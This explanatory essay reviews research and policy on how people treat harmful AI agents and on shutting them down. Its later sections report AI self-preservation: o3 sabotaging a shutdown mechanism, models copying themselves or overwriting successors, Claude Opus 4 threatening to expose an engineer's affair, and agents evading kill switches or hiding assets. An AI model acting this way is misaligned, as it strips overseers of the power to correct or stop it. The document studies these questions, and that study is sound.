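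Believing that a machine can't suffer therefore makes people harsher only if their pity would otherwise outweigh their wish for retribution. Like the daughter, Lima's participants on average wanted more punishment for the human. But they also thought the machine was hardly aware of what it had done, which is a reason to punish it less regardless of what it can feel. The survey asked how much punishment a culprit should get, and someone who answers "none" for an AI agent may still want it shut down.

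## How bad conduct changes the standing people grant a machine

Most of the robots that people felt sorry for in experiments had done nothing wrong, but the argument from low empathy is about machines that have done harm. To test it, we need to know how much concern people still have for a machine after it has done harm, and whether they lose as much concern for a human who has done harm.

### Doers and sufferers

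Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, argue that people tend to see those involved in a moral event as either doers or sufferers. The typical event has somebody who does good or harm and somebody who receives it, and anyone who looks like one finds it hard to pass for the other. In seven studies, participants thought that people who did good or evil were less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them. They also thought that the people on the receiving end were less capable of doing good or evil themselves. Gray and Wegner use the theory to explain an odd finding, that people are willing to inflict more pain on someone who does good than on someone who does nothing. (Critics have faulted the original studies for small samples and for measuring each judgment with a single question.)

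Moral typecasting can explain why people would have little pity for a harmful machine, but not why they would have less than for a harmful human. An AI agent that empties a bank account is a doer, so the theory predicts that people will see it as more capable of planning and less capable of suffering, which would make it easier for them to switch off. The theory makes the same prediction about a bookkeeper who embezzles the same amount.

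A rival theory holds that people dehumanise wrongdoers, which means denying them human qualities in general, including agency, the ability to plan and control themselves. Both theories predict that a culprit will seem less able to feel, but typecasting predicts that the culprit will seem to have plenty of agency, while dehumanisation predicts that the culprit will seem to lack it. Typecasting also applies to rescuers, because people see them as doers too, whereas dehumanisation applies only to attackers.

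Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza compared the theories for harmful people in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (2016). In all six studies, participants granted harmful people less moral standing, and lower perceived agency statistically accounted for this. One study suggested that participants mostly inferred the lack of agency from what the person had done, and that a wish to see the person punished played a smaller part.

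### A robot that attacks an old man

Swiderska and Küster (2020) studied robots as wrongdoers in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*. They ran three experiments involving a robot and an elderly man, with 125, 112 and 129 participants. In the first, participants read about a care robot that either attacked the man when he tripped or failed to support him. In the second, they saw a picture of a robot that attacked him with a club, reached out to him or did nothing. In the third, they watched short animations in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran over and knelt beside him as he fell.

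Participants rated the culprit's agency, its experience and its consciousness. The table shows how the harmful robot compared with a better-behaved one.

| Experiment | Compared with | Agency | Experience | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A robot that failed to help | Lower | No clear difference | Lower |
| Picture | A robot that reached out | No clear difference | Lower | No clear difference |
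| Animation (robots and humans combined) | A helper | Lower | Lower | Lower |

According to typecasting, people should have seen at least as much agency in the attacker as in the others. They saw less in two of the experiments and no more in the third, so Swiderska and Küster conclude that the results support the dehumanisation explanation.

There is a simpler explanation for the low agency ratings, however. The agency scale asked whether the robot could control its actions and understand right from wrong. Anyone who reads that a care robot attacked a patient has good reason to doubt both, even without a dehumanising attitude. Participants in the text experiment on the whole thought the attack was accidental, rating it 2.86 on a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), so many of them may have imagined a broken machine.

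The picture experiment is more informative about feeling because it included a robot that did nothing. Participants rated the helpful robot's capacity for experience at 3.39 out of 7, the attacker's at 2.67 and the idle robot's at 2.42. Since the attacker did not rate below the idle robot, it seems that helping made a robot appear more able to feel, not that attacking made it appear less so. Swiderska and Küster note that the helpful robot's expression may have looked like fear for the falling man, which would also have raised its rating. The result is fairly weak statistically, since the test of all three ratings together just missed significance (p = 0.070).

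An ordinary AI agent probably resembles the idle robot more than the helpful one. If people never thought it could feel much, its misconduct can't lower their estimate by much.

Only the animation experiment had a human culprit. Participants gave humans and robots similar ratings for agency (4.50 and 4.35) but rated humans much higher for experience (5.32 and 2.91). A kick lowered the ratings of both, with no sign of a larger drop for the robot, but with only about 32 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

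Participants also thought the old man suffered less when he appeared with a robot than with a human (5.68 against 6.09). Swiderska and Küster take this to mean that the same harm seems less serious when a robot inflicts it. If they are right, people might have less reason to act against a harmful robot. But those averages combine the kicks with the rescues, so the gap may have little to do with harm.

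In another experiment, the same two researchers found that good or bad intentions did not affect how much mind participants saw in the target of those intentions (Küster and Swiderska, 2020, *Seeing the mind of robots*). This differs from their finding about culprits but doesn't contradict it, because the ratings concerned the target.

### How much concern a culprit keeps

Thinking that a robot can feel is different from thinking that its feelings matter. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked more directly about moral concern in *The AI Double Standard*. In the second of their two experiments, 684 Americans read about an office assistant called Ezal, who was either a human or an AI. In one version, Ezal downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts everyone's work and gets many colleagues scolded. In the other, Ezal follows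 the normal procedure to download specialised software, and nothing much happens.

Participants then rated statements such as that Ezal deserved to be treated with respect, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Concern for Ezal | After the harmless download | After the sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.45 | 4.76 | −1.69 |
| AI | 4.89 | 3.64 | −1.25 |

The human saboteur lost more of people's concern than the AI did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). The paper's discussion reverses this result, and its averages for the individual chatbot in the first experiment don't match the text, so the second experiment is the better guide. Even so, people still had about as much concern for the human saboteur as for an AI that had done nothing wrong.

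Participants rated the innocent human 1.56 points above the innocent AI, but the guilty human only 1.12 points above the guilty AI. The gap between the guilty pair is some of the best evidence that people feel less for machines, because both had committed the same wrong. But its smaller size also suggests that experiments with harmless machines may exaggerate the difference.

It isn't clear how much the remaining gap would affect a decision about what to do with Ezal. Manoli and colleagues did not ask whether the company should dismiss the human or shut down the AI. Someone may think a person deserves both more respect and more punishment than a machine, as participants in the survey about medicine and war apparently did.

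### One bad agent and all the others

When one AI does wrong, people may think less of AIs that had nothing to do with it, an effect psychologists call moral spillover. Manoli and colleagues tested whether this happens more with AIs than with humans, which is the double standard in their paper's title.

In the first experiment, 720 people read about the same sabotage by either an unnamed chatbot assistant or human personal assistant, then rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, participants read about Ezal, then rated both AIs and humans in general.

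| Concern for the group | After the harmless download | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human assistants | 5.89 | 5.53 |
| AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 |

One assistant's misconduct hurt the reputation of chatbot assistants and human assistants about equally. But in the second experiment, concern for AIs fell by 0.63 points and concern for humans by 0.25. Manoli and colleagues report that the drop for humans was not significant (p = 0.47). This is surprising, because a drop of 0.25 would normally be hard to attribute to chance when the two averages have standard errors of only 0.05 each, as they report. It seems safer to conclude that concern for humans fell less than concern for AIs, rather than that it didn't fall at all.

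The contrast was clearer when participants rated how likely each group was to act immorally. Reading about the AI saboteur raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while reading about the human saboteur barely changed the rating for humans (4.05 to 4.15). Participants still rated humans as more likely to act immorally, even after the AI's sabotage, so the double standard is in how quickly people change their minds about each group.

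Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another and humans as varied. Participants know hundreds of humans, good and bad, so they learn little about other humans from one more saboteur. They know far less about AIs. In their review, Bonnefon and colleagues also mention that people may take one machine's bias as a sign that all machines are similarly biased.

Judging other AI agents by one agent's misconduct can be reasonable. If an agent sabotages a computer, every agent running on the same model may have the same fault, whereas a human assistant's sabotage gives no reason to suspect a coworker. The inference is much weaker for agents built on another company's model, but participants rated AIs of every kind.

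We don't know which change between the two experiments produced the difference. The second experiment gave the culprit a name, asked about much broader groups and had everyone rate both humans and AIs. "Humans in general" includes the participant and everyone they love, so their opinion of that group was perhaps unlikely to change much. A fairer test of the double standard might compare AIs in general with a group of people the participants know less about.

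Spillover could make a broad ban easier to support than the removal of one agent. After a well-publicised attack by an AI agent, a forum's members might vote to exclude all AI agents, including those that had behaved well. They would be very unlikely to exclude all humans after an attack by a human.

### Conduct, looks and displays of emotion

A harmful agent may still speak movingly or have a friendly face, which could offset some of the harm in people's judgment. A conjoint experiment measures how much each of these features matters relative to the others. Participants choose between options that differ in many ways at once. Market researchers use this method to learn, for example, whether buyers care more about a phone's battery or its camera.

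In a conjoint experiment, 1,163 Americans each saw 13 pairs of AI descriptions and chose which AI in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person saw seven of the 11 features the researchers studied. For example, one AI might express emotions "to a great extent" and have no body, while the other expressed none and looked human.

The researchers varied the features at random, so the AIs that expressed strong emotions were, on average, no more cooperative, intelligent or human-looking than those that expressed none. If participants still chose the emotional AIs more often, the emotion must have been the reason. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that participants chose to protect an AI, compared with an AI that lacked the feature completely.

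| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

Greater intelligence added 8.4 points, though every AI in the experiment had some intelligence. Being made for companionship added 8 to 12 points compared with being made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments. A robot-like body added only 6.6 points, so looking human mattered more than simply having a body.

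The researchers conclude that prosocial behaviour matters most, and suggest that people find AIs threatening and care about them only if the AIs seem well disposed. They count expressing and recognising emotions as prosocial, but an AI can express emotions without being helpful. If we count only moral judgment and cooperation as good conduct, conduct looks about as important as emotion and appearance.

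Suppose one AI cooperates fully and acts on moral judgments, but has no body and expresses no emotion. Another has a human-like body and expresses strong emotions, but doesn't cooperate and makes no moral judgments. Adding up the effects gives the first AI 41.3 points and the second 38.0, so participants would be almost evenly divided over which was worse to harm.

None of the AIs in the experiment had harmed anyone, so the results don't show whether a moving manner would help a harmful agent. The worst of them was "not at all" cooperative, which need not mean it had behaved badly. The descriptions also didn't mention whether an AI's moral judgments were any good. Participants had to choose one AI from every pair, even if they thought it fine to harm both, so the results show what makes people prefer one AI to another but not how much they care about either.

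### Judging the act and helping the machine

Manoli and colleagues varied what the assistant did, while Zhang and colleagues kept the misdeeds the same and varied the mind of Alice, the machine that committed them. Only Alice's perceived agency reliably changed people's judgments.

With harm and intention on scales from 0 to 1, their simplified equations for wrongness are:

- human: 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
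- machine with high agency: 0.198 + 0.215 × harm + 0.222 × intention + 0.310 × harm × intention
- machine with low agency: 0.198 + 0.380 × harm + 0.222 × intention

Putting the most severe harm into these equations gives the following ratings.

| Severe harm | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely accidental | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Completely deliberate | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

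People judge a machine that seems able to plan almost as they judge a human. They excuse its accidents more, and condemn its deliberate harm more, than they do with a machine that seems less able to plan. Averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, the gap between judgments of humans and machines was 0.030 for high-agency machines and 0.068 for low-agency ones. The figures for deliberate harm are less certain than those for accidents, because half of the intention ratings were 0.2 or lower.

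People may be more understanding of a mistake by an agent that seems to have thought about its actions, but judge it more harshly if it meant to do harm. Seeming to have feelings does not appear to help the agent in either case. In one version of the analysis, people gave more weight to the harm done by a machine that could feel, but this effect disappeared when Zhang and colleagues accounted for differences between individual participants.

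Whether a machine seems able to feel affects how people treat it when it has done nothing wrong. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports two experiments in which people played money games with bots. One experiment varied how human the bot looked, and the other varied how its mental abilities were described. In the Dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give the other, people gave more to a bot that seemed able to feel. In the Trust game, they were more willing to rely on a bot that seemed able to plan and act.

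These results are consistent with each other if people judge separately whether a machine acted wrongly, whether it deserves something from them, and whether they can rely on it. Believing that a machine can feel could make people kinder to it without improving their opinion of what it did.

### Could a plea for mercy restore sympathy?

None of the experiments described so far tested whether a plea for mercy restores sympathy for an AI that has deliberately done harm. The Nao that pleaded to stay switched on had been helpful. The chatbot that mislabelled pictures apologised, but its mistakes were not deliberate. The closest case is the Nao that said it was ashamed of letting four miners die, but it did not ask for mercy.

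We can only guess from results about parts of the problem, but several suggest that an agent's plea against shutdown would be less effective after misconduct. Manoli and colleagues describe four experiments, with 421 participants, in which people withheld sympathy from immoral people who needed help, even when the immoral behaviour was unrelated to their suffering. An agent facing shutdown for what it did would presumably get even less sympathy, because people could blame it for its predicament.

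People may also not believe the plea, just as they doubted that the robot George could feel pain. Wieringa and colleagues mention research suggesting that people find it eerie when a machine reacts to emotional states, and that they can cope with that feeling by denying the machine a mind. Misconduct would probably make the feeling stronger. Swiderska and Küster's participants rated how uneasy the characters made them feel, and a harmful robot scored 4.18, compared with 2.84 for a helpful one. A robot that attacks a patient and then says it is frightened might strike people as sinister.

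On the other hand, the conjoint experiment gives some reason to think a plea could work. Participants were more protective of AIs that displayed emotion or tried to avoid damage, and an agent that expresses fear and asks to stay on does both. Remorse might work even better, since it suggests that the agent can make moral judgments. Zhang and colleagues likewise suspect that guilt, regret and remorse may influence moral judgments in a way that other feelings don't. But remorse can also backfire, because an agent that says "I knew it was wrong" is admitting that it acted deliberately, which makes the act worse under their equations.

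Being helped might improve a harmful agent's standing more than anything it says. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) found that people credited a damaged robot with more capacity to feel when someone helped it, and that this was associated with more reluctance to harm it. An engineer who patiently corrected a faulty agent might therefore become fonder of it than one who only read its apology. However, the robots in the study were harmless, and the engineer might just as easily get tired of the work.

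Researchers could test the effect of a plea with a story like Ezal's. Participants would read about either the sabotage or the harmless download, with either a human or an AI as the assistant. Half of each group would then read a message in which Ezal says it is afraid of losing its place and asks for another chance. Everyone would decide whether to suspend Ezal for a month, which means much the same for a human as for a machine. If the message helped an innocent AI but not a guilty one, the earlier experiments with harmless robots would be a poor guide to how people treat harmful agents. If it helped the guilty human more than the guilty AI, that would support the argument from low empathy.

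Researchers could also ask participants whether they would give Ezal access to the company's computers again, since someone might feel sorry for a saboteur and still refuse. An agent's owner has to worry about the next task as well as the last one, and a frightened message from the agent is no reason to think the next one will go better.

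## Proposals to settle shutdown by design and law

An agent that begs for another chance may influence the people who decide its future. Developers could prevent this by building agents that never beg. Lawmakers could also decide in advance what happens to a harmful agent, regardless of how much sympathy people feel for it.

### Removing the appearance of consciousness

Suleyman wants developers to remove the illusion of consciousness from their products. An agent would never claim that it suffers or wishes to live beyond human control, and it would keep reminding users that it isn't sentient, meaning able to feel things such as pain or pleasure. Industry norms and national laws would support these design rules. Agents would have no more rights than a laptop, and they could not become legal persons or take part in elections.

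This would probably make shutdowns easier, since more people left Nao on when it objected. But people can feel for a machine that never complains, such as the robot arm whose collapse upset students. Suleyman also blames emotional language and long-term memory for the illusion. Customers pay partly for those features, however, so companies have a reason to keep them.

Owners can also restore the illusion after developers remove it. Cowen and Pearson point out that an OpenClaw agent's soul file begins by default with "You’re not a chatbot. You’re becoming someone". A rule for commercial developers would be hard to enforce against thousands of people who run free software at home and can edit that file however they like.

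A more basic problem is that Suleyman could be wrong about some future system. He is confident that today's models have no inner life. If a later model could suffer, his rule would still require it to deny this, and people might mistreat it without hearing a complaint. The denial would also provide no evidence, because a model that has learned to deny suffering will do so whether or not it suffers.

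### Feelings that fit the machine

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose that developers design AI systems to evoke feelings that suit the systems' capacities and moral standing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this proposal, called the emotional alignment design policy. A developer would violate it by making a chatbot without feelings beg for its life, or by making a sentient machine seem to have no feelings.

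This rule and Suleyman's lead to much the same design for a machine that certainly feels nothing, but they conflict over one that certainly does feel. Suleyman makes no exception for such a machine, although a defender could say he objects only to illusions. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's rule would have users feel concern for it and be uneasy about deleting it. Their unease need not prevent a shutdown, just as a vet can pity a dangerous dog and still put it down.

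The emotional alignment policy is harder to apply when nobody knows whether a machine can feel. If experts put the chance that an agent can suffer at 10%, it isn't obvious how much concern would be appropriate, or how a designer could produce that amount and no more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises this objection, arguing that the policy works only if someone can assess the system's moral standing with reasonable confidence.

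Schwitzgebel also proposes a "design policy of the excluded middle". As far as possible, developers should build only systems that clearly lack consciousness or clearly deserve moral consideration. But a developer may not be able to tell in advance which systems will have doubtful moral status, and competitors may build them anyway.

For systems whose sentience is already in doubt, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* advises designers to avoid interfaces that encourage users to infer sentience from human-like behaviour. Suleyman wants something similar, but he is confident that the machines are not sentient, while the paper's advice rests on uncertainty. This difference affects what the agent should say about itself. A designer who accepts that the question is open could have the agent tell users that nobody knows whether it can feel. Suleyman would probably reject that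 answer, since it leaves the possibility of sentience open.

### Models rewarded for saying they feel

Developers generally train language models not to claim feelings. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small, freely available models to claim them. They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?" and "Do you want to continue existing?", and used 90 for training. Each model gave several answers to each question, and its original version scored them on how strongly they expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. Training then made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies with the scores reversed, so that the least human-like answers scored highest.

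The researchers asked questions they had kept out of the training, including whether the model felt anxious that its existence would end. A model that had learned to express feelings answered that it felt "a sense of anxiety" and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". Its reversed counterpart answered that it felt no anxiety because it had no consciousness or emotions. When the researchers asked the first kind of model whether it was human, it said it was an AI.

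The researchers removed the denial of feelings, but they also rewarded expressions of feeling, and one of their criteria for human-like behaviour was that an AI tries to avoid disappearing. The anxious answer therefore doesn't show how a model would answer without pressure in either direction. To find that out, they would have had to compare it with a model never trained on the subject. Ishikawa and colleagues don't claim that the models feel anything, and the remark about being human fits Suleyman's view that models repeat the way people write about themselves.

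The experiment shows that developers have a lot of control over what models say about their feelings. It also suggests that neither manner reduces a model's ability much. The models that expressed feelings scored between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points lower than their reversed counterparts on a test of truthfulness, but were slightly more likely to give the right answer when a user had suggested an answer or disputed the right one. These were small models, and a larger one might behave differently.

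The low cost of the training is a problem for Suleyman's proposal. Ishikawa and colleagues trained all their models on computers with one or two consumer graphics cards, so if a developer releases a model that anyone can download, a hobbyist may be able to train it to say that it is afraid of being switched off.

Teaching a model to claim consciousness may also change what it says about shutdown. Ishikawa and colleagues describe a study by Chua and others in which models trained to claim consciousness also expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy, although neither was in the training text. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks. Still, a developer who wants a possibly sentient model to be open about its feelings might end up with one that argues against its own shutdown.

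### Storing retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic tried to make retirement less final by committing to preserve the weights of its models. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the year, reports that the company had also hired a researcher to work on AI welfare. Besides welfare, Anthropic cited the safety risk that models will try to avoid shutdown, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*.

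Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. A credible promise to keep a copy might therefore make some models resist less. However, Anthropic's promise covers only storing the weights, not running them again.

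Arbel and colleagues object that the weights may not be what the agent is trying to preserve. Thousands of conversations can run on the same weights, each with its own task and memory. If an agent's goals belong to one conversation, saving the weights gives it little reason to accept shutdown, because they contain nothing from that conversation. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, got its personality from a text file its owner had written, so storing the underlying model would not have preserved that personality.

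The promise could also make some people more willing to shut a model down. Someone who worries that a model might suffer may agree to store it but not to delete it, because the developer can restart a stored model if the shutdown was a mistake. The promise would do less to persuade users like those who protested to keep GPT-4o, since most of them wanted to go on talking to it. But storing a dangerous model protects the public less than deleting it, because a thief or a later manager could restart it.

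### Deterring a company that an AI runs

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in the Financial Times that his country recognise companies run by AI agents. They would have limited liability like ordinary companies, but could operate with little or no human involvement. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that a court can jail a human executive but not an AI. Without that threat, an AI might take reckless risks or exploit loopholes, and no human decision-maker would be directly responsible.

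Milei (2026), in *Legal personhood for AI companies*, replied that Harari had contradicted himself by also writing that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do everything in its power to avoid it. If so, Milei argued, an AI has more at stake than a human executive, "death rather than prison", and would prefer to stay strictly within the law. The state could seize the company's assets or dissolve it.

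A simple model shows what they disagree about. Let *g* be what an agent gains by breaking the law, *q* the chance that the authorities catch it, *A* the assets they can seize, and *S* any further value the agent places on surviving. If getting caught costs the agent everything, breaking the law pays when:

*g* > *q* × (*A* + *S*)

For a human manager, fear of prison would take the place of *S*. Harari worries that an AI has no equivalent. If *S* is zero, a company with $10,000 in assets and a 10% chance of getting caught would profit, on average, from any offence that brought in more than $1,000. Cowen and Pearson call this the judgment-proof problem, a term from the economist Steven Shavell, because liability deters only up to the value of what a court can take. Milei answers that *S* is very large.

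Milei is right that a large *S* would make an agent more careful, but it would also give the agent more reason to reduce *q* by destroying evidence or hiding money. An AI that does everything in its power to avoid bankruptcy may therefore obey the law or evade it, depending on which is easier. Harari's claims are also consistent, since an AI could be indifferent to prison and still be strongly motivated to avoid liquidation.

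Milei's argument also depends on the agent shutting down when its company is dissolved. A court can dissolve the company while the software keeps running elsewhere, perhaps with some of the money, and then *S* may be close to zero. The Buenos Aires Herald quotes Milei making the more careful claim that liquidation could deter an AI "if" it values its own survival, but the official English text of his reply doesn't include that sentence.

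He has a better argument about compensation. Someone cheated by an AI could claim against the company's assets, whereas an agent that owns nothing could not compensate them. That would be useful even if the threat of liquidation deterred no AI, provided the company had enough money left to pay.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues start from how hard it is to tell which AI did something. They imagine a user who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and the rest say they stayed within the user's instructions, so a court would have no obvious way to tell which AI to punish.

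Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court. A human owner registers it and gives an AI manager a secret digital key, which proves that an action is the company's. The manager can then give other agents limited permissions, which might let one spend up to $100 and another only inspect network settings. Legally, whatever an agent does with these permissions is the company's own act, so the company can't blame a disobedient subordinate.

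This lets courts trace every action to a human owner. The owner would normally risk only their stake in the company, but existing exceptions could make them liable for more. Courts can also take the company's assets, which matter to the AIs running it because almost any goal requires money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to guard the key and share power only with agents that have the same goals. Companies whose managers do this badly will lose money and close. Over time, the surviving companies should behave like single agents that respond to fines.

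None of this requires anyone to decide whether an AI is conscious. A judge could close an A-corp like any other insolvent business, whatever the AIs inside it said about their fears. But the arrangement adds a financial reason to resist a shutdown. The owner of a profitable A-corp would lose money if it closed, and might fight the closure in court without feeling anything for the agents.

Cowen and Pearson's main objection is what they call the incidence problem, the gap between whatever makes a decision and whatever the law punishes. An agent could act illegally without using its key, or spread its activities over many companies so that losing one hardly mattered. It could also leak the key, so that a signature would no longer show who had acted. Their essay is about "untethered" agents, which no one can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or organisation. An A-corp must have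 a human owner, so it doesn't fit an agent that has none.

The scheme would work better if agents could do very little without registering. Cowen and Pearson discuss a suggestion by Shruti Rajagopalan to treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality, so that any law-abiding provider may refuse to serve it. Companies that rent out computing power could enforce this, but not against an agent that ran on its owner's hardware or used stolen credentials.

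### Laws against AI personhood

Some American lawmakers take the opposite approach to Milei's. Cowen and Pearson report that a handful of US states have introduced bills that would explicitly bar AI from legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property or go to court in its own name.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against AI personhood. They argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that even if they were, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. This problem gets worse as AI systems increasingly work in swarms, because it is hard to say which member of a swarm would hold the rights. The same difficulty led Arbel and colleagues to propose the A-corp.

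A permanent ban on AI personhood would be hard to justify if an AI turned out to be sentient. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that anything that merits moral consideration merits legal protection. It tentatively suggests such protections for AI and a tax on creating or using systems that show signs of being moral patients. A ban on personhood need not rule out either, because the law can protect something without making it a person, as laws against animal cruelty already do.

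Cowen and Pearson describe another objection, from Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*. An agent with its own goals but no rights has no lawful way to pursue them. A human who catches it breaking the law will have a reason to shut it down, so its best strategy may be to disempower people first. Giving it property would give it a lawful way to pursue its goals and something to lose. Cowen and Pearson doubt that this would restrain a badly misaligned agent, and they worry that owning money could make agents more selfish.

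A personhood ban would prevent an agent from going to court to contest its own shutdown, but it would not stop people from contesting the shutdown on the agent's behalf. GPT-4o had no legal rights, but its defenders still delayed its removal. The ban also would not stop an owner from keeping a harmful agent running, unless another law required the owner to switch it off.

### What Americans say about rights and bans

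In Sentience Institute surveys of American adults, support for legal rights for sentient AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2023. Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% to 62% over the same period. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for a ban had reached 66% by late 2024, based on a representative sample of 1,099 people. These percentages include people who only "somewhat" agree and exclude those with no opinion.

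A ban on sentient AI would go further than the excluded middle policy, which allows machines that clearly deserve moral consideration. People may support a ban because they don't want machines to suffer, fear what sentient machines would do, or both. In the 2024 sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed and another 38% were unsure, so some respondents may have thought a ban would come too late to prevent it.

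Pauketat and colleagues also put the survey's questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where many researchers recruit participants. These people had more experience with AI but expressed less moral concern for it, and only 57% supported the ban. Experiments with participants from Prolific may therefore underestimate the general public's concern for machines.

Support for rights looks much lower in a June 2026 poll of 2,585 registered voters. According to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 77% said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% (21% of those aged 18 to 29) said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The Sentience Institute asked about sentient AI, while this poll asked about advanced AI and also mentioned personhood. That difference in wording, rather than a collapse in support since 2023, may explain much of the gap.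 In that case, many people would change their minds if they came to believe that an AI could feel.

Neither survey measures how people would treat a particular agent. Someone can call AI a tool in a poll and still object when a company retires the chatbot they talk to every night. The 11% could also matter more than it seems, since the protest that brought GPT-4o back in 2025 came from a small minority of ChatGPT's users. The Sentience Institute's 2024 survey predates that protest and the attack on Hugging Face, either of which could have changed people's opinions. According to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), the institute ran another wave in 2025.

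### When the switch doesn't work

All these measures matter less if people can't shut the agent down. Cowen and Pearson argue that a kill switch that sometimes fails could make the remaining agents harder to control, just as an incomplete course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria behind. Any untethered agents that are better at detecting or evading shutdown would be the ones to survive and copy themselves.

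Suppose 1,000 harmful agents are loose and ten of them are good at evading shutdown. A shutdown stops 99% of the ordinary agents and half of the evasive ones. About ten ordinary agents and five evasive ones survive, so the evasive share rises from 1% to a third. If the survivors copy themselves until there are 1,000 again, a second shutdown with the same success rates leaves about seven ordinary agents and 170 evasive ones. The first shutdown stops 98.5% of all the agents, but the second stops only about 82%.

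This is a reason to improve the switch rather than leave all 1,000 agents running. The calculation also assumes that the survivors can copy themselves and that nobody improves the switch between attempts. Those assumptions may be reasonable for agents on computers nobody can find, but they are much less reasonable for an agent on its developer's servers, where the developer can cut the power and study what went wrong.

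Cowen and Pearson also argue that an agent that knows it faces shutdown has nothing to lose, so it has no reason to cooperate and every reason to gather resources to protect itself. A fined agent still has a future, and so a reason to keep obeying the law. They cite tests in which models facing replacement sometimes tried to copy themselves or overwrite their successors. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to avoid shutdown by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The researchers had designed that test to leave the model only two options, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could survive by following the rules.

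An operator can avoid some of this danger by giving no warning, since an agent that doesn't know about its shutdown can't prepare for it. But other agents may learn what happened and expect the same. The contrast between shutdown and fines is also limited because, as Cowen and Pearson acknowledge, a fine that leaves an agent unable to pay for computing power effectively shuts it down.

Being willing to stop an agent is different from being able to. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun could apparently have stopped it but left it running. The woman whose agent was deleting her emails wanted to stop it but couldn't do so from her phone. Suleyman's design rules might have made Rathbun's owner less curious about the agent, but they would not have helped the woman, who needed a stop button that worked.

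An owner who is reluctant to shut down an agent may also lose the ability to do it. If the agent can copy itself and the owner delays for a day out of sympathy, it may be running on ten other computers by the time they decide.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would ban developers from creating AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal in September 2026 and 25% opposed it. The question combined the pause with the ban, so we don't know how many would support the ban alone. As described, the ban also wouldn't cover a less intelligent agent that had become good at avoiding shutdown.
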